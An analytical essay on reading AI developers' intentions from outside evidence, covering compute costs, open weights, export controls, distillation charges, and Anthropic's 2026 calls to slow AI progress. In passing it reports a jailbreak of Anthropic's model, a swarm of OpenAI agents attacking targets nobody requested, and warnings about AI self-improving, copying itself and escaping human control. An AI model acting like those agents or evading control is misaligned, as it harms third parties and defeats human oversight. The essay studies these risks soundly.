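### The $5.576 million figure

DeepSeek put the cost of training V3 at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU-hours at an assumed rental price of $2 an hour. Those hours include the main training stage, 119,000 hours of training the model to handle longer texts, and 5,000 hours of post-training, which turns a raw model into a usable assistant. DeepSeek said the figure excluded earlier research and test runs. Because it counts only an assumed rent for chips, it also excludes salaries and what the company paid for its hardware.

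The figure roughly supports the conclusion of some early readers, such as the programmer Simon Willison, that it was now possible to train a model near the 2024 frontier for less than $6 million. Willison pointed out that Meta's Llama 3.1 405B had taken about 11 times as many GPU-hours as DeepSeek V3. Many others took $6 million to be the cost of developing the model. The newsletter Interconnects disputed the number in *DeepSeek V3 and the actual cost of training frontier AI models*, then added a correction that it objected mostly to the public reaction, since DeepSeek had explained what the number excluded.

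SemiAnalysis published much higher figures. In *DeepSeek Debates*, Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025) estimated that DeepSeek had access to around 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, and that its servers cost about $1.6 billion, plus $944 million to operate. On that estimate, the V3 run used about 4% of the chips.

The two sets of figures are compatible because DeepSeek priced one training run, while SemiAnalysis priced the whole stock of machines. DeepSeek shared those machines with High-Flyer, the hedge fund that created it, and they were also used for trading, research and customer work. So $1.6 billion isn't the true cost of V3, nor does $5.576 million cover the cost of becoming able to build it. SemiAnalysis's figures are also outside estimates, with much less published detail behind them than DeepSeek's GPU-hours.

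DeepSeek published no compute figure for R1, the reasoning model it built on V3. Patel and colleagues wrote that the omission was deliberate, because the figure would have shown that DeepSeek had more chips than its story suggested. A company with chips to hide would certainly leave the figure out. But so would a company protecting its methods, and few developers of closed models publish theirs, so the likelihood ratio is not far above one. The V3 report also counts somewhat against deliberate deception, since a company trying to mislead readers about its resources had little reason to state beside the price which costs it excluded.

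The argument about American export controls went wrong in a similar way. According to Patel and colleagues, the controls had come too late to stop DeepSeek from acquiring its chips. High-Flyer had bought 10,000 older Nvidia chips in 2021, before any restrictions, and Nvidia had designed the H800 to comply with an earlier version of the rules. V3 was therefore a poor test of the tighter controls that followed. Yet they reported that a popular story in January 2025 was that DeepSeek was so efficient that nobody needed more compute, which would mean that restricting China's access to chips would achieve little. They also expected costs to fall whatever China did, citing estimates that the compute needed for a given capability drops by a factor of four each year.

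Later evidence fits poorly with the idea that DeepSeek no longer needed many chips. Channel Insider's *DeepSeek Eyes 160,000 Huawei Chips for China AI Data Center* (2026), citing Bloomberg, reported a plan for at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site in Inner Mongolia. That is nearly 80 times the number of chips used in the V3 run, though the two types of chip differ in speed.

An observer can't tell from the order why DeepSeek chose Huawei. It may have been unable to get enough Nvidia chips, it may have wanted a supplier that Washington could not cut off, or officials may have pressed it to buy Chinese. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to keep preferring Western chips for training, when they can get them, for at least the next few years, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unstable and poorly documented. If that is right, a preference for Huawei's product is the least likely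 explanation. The Council on Foreign Relations has published an argument that China's shortage will get worse, and that the United States would erode its own lead by selling China large numbers of Nvidia's H200 chips.

### A smaller run can serve a larger ambition

The size of a developer's training runs over time may be a misleading guide to its ambition. OpenAI had increased training compute by about 100 times with each whole-numbered generation of GPT, but GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. An analyst at a rival company who knew only this might have concluded that OpenAI was short of chips or had lost faith in larger models. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, the change seemed to confirm headlines about the end of scaling, the practice of improving models by training them with more compute.

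Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) gives a more convincing explanation. Until about September 2024, developers typically spent a hundred times as much compute on the main training stage as on post-training. New techniques for training models to reason then made post-training far more productive. In Epoch AI's rough illustration, a developer that once had to spend $200 million on main training and $2 million on post-training could now match the result by spending $20 million on main training and the same $2 million on post-training.

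OpenAI could in principle have applied the new techniques to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI argues that this would have taken more experiments, data and time than the company had. Anthropic's models were beating OpenAI's at programming, and customers had been expecting something called GPT-5 since late 2023. OpenAI therefore improved a smaller model as far as it could and released it.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's total spending on compute for research and development probably rose, from about $5 billion in 2024 to about $9 billion in 2025. Epoch AI derived these numbers from press reports of OpenAI's projections and calls them quite uncertain. But if they are even roughly right, OpenAI spent more on research and development compute even as its final training run shrank. Most of the money went on experiments, which are even harder for outsiders to observe than a finished model.

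This account of OpenAI's motives is itself an inference from outside, but it is stronger than the idea of a retreat because it also explains the rising research budget and why GPT-5 outperformed its predecessor on many useful tasks. It came with a prediction that the next flagship model would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, but outsiders cannot easily check the prediction without a public estimate of the model's training compute.

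The size of a rival's latest training run is therefore a poor guide to what the rival wants. Total research spending would be a better guide if the analyst could find it, and company accounts sometimes provide it. When the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai disclosed their finances, Epoch AI used the figures to compare what they spent on their final training runs with their wider spending.

### Whose chips, and for what purpose

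Even a perfect estimate of a site's capacity doesn't show who is using it. SpaceXAI owns Colossus 1, once the largest AI data centre in the world, but Epoch AI lists Anthropic as its user. An analyst who inferred SpaceXAI's plans from activity there could be describing Anthropic's work instead. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (2026) names Google DeepMind as the user of a Google site in Omaha but marks the entry "speculative".

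Data centre owners and users often keep their arrangements secret. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing capacity five leading developers use, but all five belong to American companies, so it would not help with a Chinese developer. Epoch AI also thinks that most AI compute probably does not go to frontier AI. The analyst should therefore start by assuming that a new site is more likely to be used for something other than frontier AI, and look for evidence specific to that site.

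The table lists some moves visible to outside observers, along with the evidence that would help distinguish the possible plans behind them.

| Observation | Plans it fits | What would help tell them apart |
|---|---|---|
| **A site's power supply doubles** | Serving more customers; a larger training run; securing electricity before a competitor does | Customer contracts; how soon chips follow the power; an army contract for the site's output |
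| **Construction pauses** | Lack of money or parts; a redesign; a move elsewhere; a decision to slow down | New permits at other sites; cancelled or continuing chip orders |
| **A new model uses less training compute than the last** | A better method; a shortage of chips; reduced ambition | The model's performance; total research spending; the size of the next run |
| **A developer reports a very low training cost** | Real efficiency; a narrow definition of cost; an attempt to hide chips | What the figure excludes; whether GPU-hours fit the model's size; customs records |
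| **A developer publishes no compute figure** | Protecting its methods; hiding a lead; hiding a shortage | Whether it published such figures before; whether competitors do; limits on customer use |
| **A company switches to domestic chips** | No access to foreign ones; official pressure; long-term independence | Whether it still buys foreign chips when it can; which chips it uses for training |

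## Reading releases, open models and restricted access

Suppose the company with the doubled power supply now releases a model. The analyst, who could previously only estimate what the company might be building, can now test the model herself. If it can find flaws in unfamiliar software, she knows without having to trust the company that it had that capability by the release date. She may still wonder how much of the model is the company's own work.

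The test gives her only a minimum for what the company can do. The company may already use a better model internally, or it may have finished this one months ago and waited to release it. The release date may reflect a competitor's launch, an investor's deadline or a delay to something else.

In November 2026 the Chinese developer Z.AI released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters. It claimed that a new design let the model match others with two or three trillion. Z.AI had also planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly three trillion parameters, that month, but the larger model was running late, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026), a Reuters report based on unnamed sources. An observer who saw only the release of GLM-5.4 might have concluded that Z.AI had chosen efficiency over size.

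Releasing a model does not guarantee future access to it. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can switch it off, or a government can force the developer to. If the weights are open, people who have downloaded them can keep using the model.

### The gap between internal and public models

Observers often rank developers by the test scores of their public models. The ranking is reliable only if developers hold their models back for similar lengths of time. A rough correction is

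best internal score = public score + monthly improvement × months since the developer finished the public model

Suppose company A's public model scores 150 and company B's scores 148, and both companies improve by one point a month. A finished its public model one month ago and B finished its own six months ago. A's best internal model would then score about 151 and B's about 154. The public ranking would put A two points ahead, while A's best internal model would be about three points behind B's.

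The analyst knows when the companies released their models, but not when they finished them. If each could have finished its model between one and six months ago, B could be anywhere from seven points behind to three ahead. The assumption that both companies improve at the same rate adds uncertainty.

Safeguards can also hide a model's capability. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5 to a smaller group. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards, according to The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. When Fable 5's safeguards blocked a question about cybersecurity or biology, Anthropic's chatbot passed the question to an older model, Opus 4.8. An outsider who ran a hacking benchmark through the chatbot might therefore have been testing Opus 4.8 instead of Fable 5.

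An analyst who knows about this gap may overcorrect and assume without evidence that a rival has a secret model. She can partly check this assumption against her estimate of the rival's training compute. If the rival's known sites could not have supported a training run of record size, it is less likely to have a hidden model that needed one, though it may have other sites or better methods.

### Why Chinese developers publish their weights

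Many leading Chinese developers release open weights, and outsiders offer commercial, technical and political explanations.

The commercial explanation for releasing open models is that free models attract users. CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft* reports that Chinese open-weight models are gaining popularity because customers can adapt them, run them outside the cloud and usually pay less. Meta published the weights of Llama 3.1 without encouragement from a Chinese ministry, so a developer can have business reasons for releasing a model openly.

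Another explanation is a shortage of chips. Serving a popular model takes chips every day, and a developer that publishes the weights lets customers use their own. There is good evidence of a shortage. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced American chips in overseas data centres. Moonshot AI, another Chinese developer, expects the interval between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses access to those chips entirely, according to The Business Times' sources. But a shortage explains slow releases better than open ones, because a company with too few chips could also keep its model closed and charge more for it.

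The political explanation is that Beijing wants cheap AI throughout Chinese industry, and open models suit that aim. In January 2026 eight government agencies published a policy package on AI in manufacturing, which The Straits Times' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* describes as supporting model training and fine-tuning for industry. However, DeepSeek had published V3's weights about a year earlier, so the package can't explain how the practice of releasing open models began.

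An open release is about equally likely under each of these explanations, so it should barely change an analyst's probabilities. A change of practice would be more useful. If several developers closed their models within weeks of a ministry meeting, she should suspect state policy. If one developer began reserving its best model for paying customers once it had enough chips, she could give more weight to a chip shortage as the reason for its earlier open releases.

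### Why developers restrict access

Anthropic initially limited Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at exploiting software flaws, to a group of partners. Gold (2026), in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*, quotes the company's stated purpose, which was "to secure the world's most critical software". In September 2026 OpenAI said it would limit GPT-6 Astra's full cyber functions to a small group of testers.

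A company could impose such restrictions out of caution, for marketing, to save compute or to preserve a national advantage. The table compares what each motive would lead a company to do with what Anthropic did.

| Possible motive | What a developer would probably do | What Anthropic did |
|---|---|---|
| **Caution** | Block dangerous uses and accept some lost business | Blocked some cybersecurity and biology questions; began keeping Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days to investigate misuse |
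| **Marketing** | Publicise the danger, then sell a version soon | Called Mythos-class models too dangerous for the public; launched Fable 5 eight days after announcing that it had filed to sell shares |
| **Scarce compute** | Ration heavy use, harmless or not | Limited Fable 5 to half of many subscribers' weekly quotas for a week in July |
| **National advantage** | Favour domestic users and keep foreigners out | Planned to extend Mythos 5 to overseas partners as well as American ones |

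Scarce compute is a poor explanation for the blocked questions, because a developer trying to save chips has no reason to block biology in particular. It better explains the small group of partners. Caution and marketing are harder to tell apart, and Anthropic could easily have had both motives. Keeping customers' data looks like credible evidence of caution, since Anthropic said the policy carried "real costs" with customers, but a company that sells itself as careful may recover those costs later.

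Sometimes a developer restricts access because a government asked it to. Ghaffary and Eastland report in *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model* that OpenAI, at the US government's request, first offered GPT-5.6 only to partners the administration had approved. OpenAI said it did not want this to become normal practice. An observer abroad who treated the limited release as OpenAI's own strategy would have misjudged the company.

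### The June 2026 suspension

On 12 June, three days after launching Fable 5, Anthropic received an export control order. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the order barred all foreign nationals from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign staff. To make sure it complied, Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, whom the order did not cover.

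A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department sent the letter, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). Other senior officials helped shape the decision. Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a jailbreak, a way past a model's safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it on 11 June during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did that day.

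The call sounds less accidental in Politico's account, relayed in Hindustan Times' *90-min ultimatum, tense calls, wellness retreat*, in which Amazon was answering the administration's request for feedback. Bessent, White House chief of staff Susie Wiles and other officials then met to decide how to respond. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had three calls with officials, including Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick.

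NDTV's *Inside 24-Hour Talks That Led White House To Act* quotes a senior White House official who called the order "a last resort" that followed hours of begging Anthropic to cooperate. A source familiar with Anthropic said the company had no earlier warning and got a 90-minute deadline. Both accounts may be partly right. A person close to Anthropic put the first contact at around noon, which would be a little over five hours before the letter arrived.

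The reasons are also disputed. The letter gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic believed it was about the jailbreak, and said the demonstration it reviewed had found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. A senior official instead blamed the company's response to the government's concerns (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

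Anthropic had already refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a supply-chain blacklist. This conflict gave officials a motive to retaliate, but it doesn't show that they acted on it. The dispute had also been showing signs of easing, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*.

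On 26 June Lutnick allowed selected partners to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June the department lifted the controls on both models. He wrote that Anthropic had promised to deter and address security risks and agreed to work with the government on standards for future models. If Washington had decided to reserve such models for Americans, it probably would not have lifted the controls after 18 days. The reversal fits better with a hurried response to the jailbreak. It also fits an attempt to gain influence over later releases, since the government obtained a promise about them.

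Europeans saw a larger danger in the shutdown. Thomas Regnier, a European Commission spokesman, said that emergency measures must "not be discriminatory against partners" and called the episode further evidence that Europe needed technological sovereignty, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic shutdown sparks sovereignty debate across Europe*. Benjamin Haddad, France's minister for European affairs, took it as a sign that the geopolitical battle over AI was accelerating. Antena 3's *Politicienii europeni, după blocarea accesului la Anthropic* reports his comments and those of Tom Tugendhat, a former British security minister, who denied that the shutdown was a misunderstanding or a mistake.

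Regnier's conclusion about sovereignty doesn't depend on Washington's motives. The order showed that the United States could cut Europeans off from a leading model overnight, and that remained true after the reversal. Tugendhat's claim is about those motives, and the reported phone call and hurried meetings give reason to doubt it.

### The distillation charge

American officials say the developers of several leading Chinese models extracted some of their models' capabilities from American ones. If so, anyone who tests these models is likely to give their developers too much credit.

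In this technique, called distillation, a developer collects answers from a capable "teacher" model and trains a "student" model on them. In one example from The Straits Times, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them and used the resulting 10,750 examples to further train one of Alibaba's Qwen models. Distillation is common and legal in itself, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' answers to train competing systems.

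In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of distilling American companies' AI models on an industrial scale. Their report, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026), alleges that the companies took billions of tokens through millions of requests, starting in late 2024 or earlier, and hid behind resellers and shared premium subscriptions. According to Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026), signs of this include accounts that run day and night and new subscriptions that reach their limits almost immediately. Such patterns can expose automated collection, but they don't show who ordered it.

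Some of the charges are specific, such as the agencies' claim that MiniMax tried to trick Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, into believing it was a MiniMax product. The entries on DeepSeek and Moonshot list models and skills but not the account records an outsider would need to check the claims. DeepSeek's entry also lists GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek used between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train V3 and R1, but OpenAI did not release GPT-5 until August 2025. The agencies may have meant later versions of DeepSeek's models, or they may have made a mistake.

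American laboratories have published their own claims of copying. Anthropic alleged that three Chinese developers held more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. According to Lin's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models*, OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract protected reasoning from its models and linked some of the activity to people associated with Moonshot. The laboratories can see the accounts, so they are well placed to detect copying, but they compete with the companies they accuse, and outsiders can't inspect their records.

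The evidence that some copying took place is fairly strong, since it includes Chinese researchers' own papers as well as the American claims. It is less clear how much the copying mattered. The agencies infer from its scale and sophistication that distillation is the "critical core" of these companies' work. The token count isn't enough to confirm or refute that. Ten billion tokens would be only about 0.07% of the 14.8 trillion used to train DeepSeek-V3, but a few thousand good answers can be valuable in post-training.

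The effects of American companies' tighter safeguards provide better evidence. One person familiar with Z.AI's plans said the tighter safeguards contributed to GLM-5.5's delay. If so, Z.AI depended on distillation to some extent. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations described distillation as only one factor, alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model design. Moonshot has denied that distillation produced the gains in its Kimi K3 model.

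China's embassy in Washington called the allegations a deliberate attack on the country's AI industry, and China's foreign ministry said they were unfounded. Chinese officials were less dismissive in private talks in July, according to an American official. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft, but made no firm commitments.

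Even proof that a company copied a model would not show that the Chinese state told it to. The agencies say only that the government was "likely" aware of the copying. By mid-2026 the government would have known about it whether or not it had ordered it, because American officials had complained to it directly. Awareness therefore has a likelihood ratio close to one, which means it is very weak evidence that the state ordered the copying.

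Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese documents and found that government papers encouraged distillation in industry but did not instruct companies to distil American models. One unnamed source also said that Chinese developers had recently asked their regulator where ordinary use of foreign models ended and organised collection began. Companies following a detailed state plan would have had less need to ask, although a single source is weak evidence. An order to collect American models' answers, or state funding tied to doing so, would be much stronger evidence of state direction than even a large number of suspicious accounts.

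## Reading safety claims, pauses and calls to slow down

The company with the doubled data centre now announces that it will postpone its next training run for safety reasons. The analyst can't test this claim the way she could test the company's released model. The company may believe the risk is serious, or it may only want regulators, customers and rivals to think so. To judge which, she has to work out how much a company would lose by postponing in each case.

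### When a cost is informative

A costly signal has to meet a condition with two parts. Being believed must be worth more than the signal costs a sincere sender, or nobody would send it. It must also be worth less than the signal costs an insincere sender, or everybody would:

cost to the sincere < benefit of being believed < cost to the insincere

A sincere company can lose less from a delay than an insincere one. Both lose the same sales, but the sincere company gets something it wants, such as time to fix its safeguards, which the insincere company doesn't value.

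Suppose that a company gains 100 from being believed, and that delaying would lose a sincere company 60 and an insincere one 150. The sincere company comes out 40 ahead by delaying, while the insincere one would end up 50 behind. Only the sincere company delays, so the analyst can infer sincerity from a delay. If the insincere company would lose only 80, it comes out 20 ahead by delaying. Both kinds then delay and the likelihood ratio is one, despite the insincere company's loss of 80. The analyst therefore needs to show both that a pause led to a large loss and that an insincere company would have lost more by pausing than it gained from being believed.

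She will rarely know these costs. But suppose she is sure that a sincere company would delay, and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that an insincere company's cost is below 100. The likelihood ratio is then 4. If she started at 50%, a delay should raise her confidence that the company is sincere to 80%.

If the company is ahead of its rivals and calls on everyone to slow down, a general slowdown would also protect its lead, which might be worth another 70. An insincere leader would then gain 170 and lose 150, so it would make the call too. A company that was behind would have no lead to protect, so its call would be stronger evidence of sincerity, unless it expected to catch up during the slowdown.

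The extra 70 depends on the rivals agreeing. If there is only a one-in-ten chance that they will, the expected gain is only 7, and the loss of 150 again deters an insincere leader. But the loss is a deterrent only if the leader slows down whatever the others do. If it offers to slow down only if rivals join in, it avoids the loss when they refuse. So the analyst should give more weight to what a leader does alone than to what it proposes for everyone.

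### Four ways to make a signal costly

In *Decoding Intentions* (2023), Imbrie, Daniels and Toner of CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, applied four signalling mechanisms to AI: tying hands, sinking costs, instalment costs and reducible costs. James Fearon described the first two in a 1997 article on foreign policy, and Kai Quek later added the other two.

| Mechanism | When the sender pays | Example in AI | Main weakness |
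|---|---|---|---|
| **Tying hands** | Only if it breaks its word | A public commitment to test models | The audience may not punish a broken promise |
| **Sunk costs** | At the start, whatever happens later | Building large facilities for testing AI | The money is gone, so it gives no reason to continue |
| **Instalment costs** | Over time, after the commitment | Tools that account for how a data centre uses its chips | The sender can stop paying |
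| **Reducible costs** | At the start, but later actions can offset them | Investment in models whose workings people can interpret | An insincere sender may recover the cost too |

CSET defines a costly signal as a statement or action that will harm the sender if it backs down or fails to follow through. This definition fits tying hands best, since a sender bears a sunk cost even if it keeps its word. It also doesn't compare sincere senders with insincere ones. A testing laboratory might cost a billion dollars and still show little about a company's intentions if the company needed it anyway to sell to banks.

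The first of the brief's three case studies concerns military AI and autonomy. Governments usually think about whether to reveal or conceal a military capability, and the brief urges them to also consider how to reveal it and through which channel. An observer who doesn't know the technology well may misread even an honest disclosure.

The second case study covers "democratic AI", the American practice of building commitments to human rights and privacy into AI policy. This signal can harm the United States more than it intended. Some of its partners do not share the principles, and others can accuse it of hypocrisy when it falls short of them. Harm that a sender did not foresee is poor evidence of its resolve, because the sender never chose to accept it.

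The brief's third case study, on private companies and large language models, discusses Anthropic's decision to hold back its first Claude model until another company had released something similarly capable. It treats the delay as an instalment cost and as evidence that Anthropic wanted to avoid the corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to provoke. Toner, who co-wrote the brief, was on the board of OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, when it appeared, so she had no obvious reason to flatter Anthropic. But a young company might also have delayed because it was short of chips. A delay also can't reassure rivals until someone tells them about it.

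### The September 2026 dispute

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay calling for slower improvement in AI capabilities. He gave two reasons. The first was that AI was increasingly helping to build its own successors, a process researchers call recursive self-improvement, and that this could outrun people's ability to control it. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, including the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

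His plan had three steps. Independent evaluators would work inside each company with access similar to an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else.

Amodei combined his slowdown plan with proposed measures against China. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that he asked Washington to stop selling China powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment, and to crack down on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that he wanted stronger protection against model theft and unauthorised distillation. He also argued that democracies should slow down only as much as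 they could without losing their lead over China.

Chinese officials and state media read the essay as an attempt to contain China. The commerce ministry called it further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony". OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceXAI's Elon Musk had supported Amodei, and China Daily described the three men's calls as a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The Global Times, another state newspaper, called the proposal a "Cold War playbook".

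The evidence of coordination was thin. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* points out that neither Altman nor Musk endorsed the whole plan. Altman agreed on pacing and promised to admit evaluators, while Musk wrote only "Dario is right." Competitors who shared the worry, or wanted to appear to, could have replied that way without coordinating.

The containment reading is partly correct. Amodei openly asked for measures to hold China back, so Chinese readers only had to infer that the safety argument was a pretext. Some Western critics thought the plan would help China instead, including Leavy (2026) in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. If observers can't agree on which side a proposal helps, its likely effects are a poor guide to its author's motives.

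### China's safety framework

On 14 September, the same day as the China Daily editorial, the Chinese standards committee TC260 released its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). According to its preface, AI was beginning to accelerate by improving itself, and people needed to watch for the possibility that it would develop beyond human foresight and control. Amodei had given much the same risk as his first reason for slowing down.

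Officials would almost certainly have published the framework even if Amodei had not written his essay, which appeared two days earlier. Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) describes the framework as the third in a series, after editions in 2024 and 2025, and says that the committee released it at the opening of a national cybersecurity week. It runs to about 130 pages in Chinese and English, with an appendix on managing the risks of AI agents, and the committee drew on research institutes and companies to prepare it. Officials could still have added a sentence to the preface over a weekend in response to the essay.

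According to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, the 2024 edition had already said that future AI might acquire resources, copy itself and compete with people for control. The 2025 edition added a principle of preventing loss of control. It is therefore hard to argue that Amodei invented the danger to frighten Washington, because Chinese regulators had been warning Chinese companies about something similar for two years.

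The shared concern doesn't mean Beijing wants a slowdown. TC260 makes promoting AI innovation its first priority. China has not proposed placing independent monitors inside AI companies, and relies instead on developers' obligations, state-backed standards and outside testing, according to CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*. Publishing a framework also requires little of a government, so the repeated warnings are better evidence of regulators' worries than of what they would give up.

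On Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, Kendra Schaefer, a researcher at the consultancy Trivium, argued that China takes AI risk seriously but rejects the premise that its own progress is the problem. Her reading fits both the hostile editorials and the framework, and the foreign ministry's statements support it. On 14 September the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, condemned "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition". A day later, as reported in ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026), he called for stronger safeguards to prevent AI from "getting out of control". An American official who heard only the first statement would have underestimated the overlap between the two sides.

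### Was the call to slow down sincere?

Amodei's essay has three plausible readings. On the sincere reading, he thinks the danger justifies slowing down even if Anthropic loses ground. On the self-interested reading, he wants to protect a lead or sell shares, and safety is a useful argument. On the mixed reading, he believes in the danger but will slow down only as far as Anthropic and the United States can while staying ahead.

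| | Sincere | Self-interested | Mixed | What happened by December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Slowing alone** | Yes, even at the expense of the lead | Only for show | Yes, within limits | Anthropic said it had delayed its next pre-training run by at least six weeks |
| **Waiting before using a new model to build the next** | As long as it asks of others | Little or none | Shorter than it asks of others | 14 days, against 60 to 90 proposed for law |
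| **Products** | Some delays | On schedule | Mostly on schedule | New models in September and November; later ones held back |
| **Chip controls** | Perhaps negotiable | Kept | Kept | Kept |
| **After the share sale** | Campaign continues | Interest fades | Campaign continues | A second essay 11 days later |

The demand for chip controls is weaker evidence of a pretext than it looks. Amodei had openly argued for them on other grounds long before September, so he didn't need to invent a safety crisis to ask for them. In January he compared selling advanced AI chips to China with selling nuclear weapons to North Korea, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026). Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that in July he asked for tighter controls, action on distillation and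 mandatory safety testing.

That history counts against a purely sincere reading. Anthropic argued in an earlier paper that action on export controls and distillation might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" for the United States and its allies. Amodei wrote in September that coordinated pacing would not sacrifice commercial advantage or the American lead. Proposing to slow down on those terms does not show that he would also do so on less favorable ones.

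Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei called for it to slow down. Anthropic corresponds to the leader in the earlier example, who had the extra 70 to gain. Karpf accepts for the sake of argument that Amodei's concern is genuine, but doubts that the industry should police itself.

The second essay is better evidence because it describes steps Anthropic took alone. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei still supported export controls and set out principles for legislation. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training, the main training stage, for its next model from November to January, and would wait longer if its safety work was not ready. It had also paused the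 general release of new frontier models. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) adds that dozens of technical staff had moved to safety and related work, with more than a hundred to follow, while small-scale research continued.

Some critics thought the measures too small to matter. One of these measures was the new 14-day waiting period, during which Anthropic would not use a frontier model to make later models more capable. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumed for the sake of argument that AI would need six more generations of Claude to become critically dangerous. The six waits would then add 84 days. He expected Anthropic to do far more if it believed its warnings. This is a fair point against the sincere reading and a weaker one against the mixed reading.

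*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that Anthropic kept releasing products. Claude Opus 5.5 came out ten days after the first essay, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 came out ten days before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November. The shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay. If investors were rewarding the delay, it may have cost an insincere company nothing. But an index provider was adding the stock to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy, so the rise doesn't show whether investors were rewarding the delay.

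This example uses invented figures to show how the evidence might combine. It starts by giving a one-in-three probability to each of three readings, that Amodei is sincere, that he is self-interested and that his motives are mixed. The probability of a six-week delay is 0.6 if he is sincere, 0.2 if he is self-interested and 0.5 if his motives are mixed. The probabilities of major releases continuing through early November are 0.3, 0.9 and 0.8, in the same order. Multiplying the probabilities for each reading and rescaling the results to total 100% gives about 53% for mixed motives and about 24% for each of the others.

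The mixed reading seems to fit almost any combination of restraint and ambition, so it is worth holding only if it rules something out. It would count against this reading if Anthropic kept slowing down after a competitor had clearly overtaken it, or if Anthropic rushed ahead while it still had a comfortable lead.

### What outsiders could confirm

Ma Jihua, a Chinese telecoms analyst, predicted on 16 September that no company would actually slow down (Qi, 2026, *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*). Anthropic's delay would prove him wrong if it was real, but nobody outside the company saw the original schedule or will see the new run start.

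The best public evidence of a delay is in the prospectus Anthropic filed on 26 October. As Tech Trenches points out, the company told investors there that it had recently chosen to delay pre-training a new base model for more than a month. A company can face legal penalties for a false statement in a prospectus, so inventing a delay there would have been riskier than inventing one in an essay. The disclosure supports the existence of a delay but not its exact dates, and it doesn't show how fast Anthropic would otherwise have moved.

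Evaluators embedded in AI companies could confirm more. By late November the research organisation METR had begun such work at Anthropic and had published a finding that the company's models were improving nearly twice as fast with AI help. But in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi Mowshowitz judges that companies have not delivered the full employee-like access they promised, partly because they have intellectual property to protect. Such access is an instalment cost, meaning one that a company takes on over time, so the company can reduce access later without announcing that it has broken its promise.

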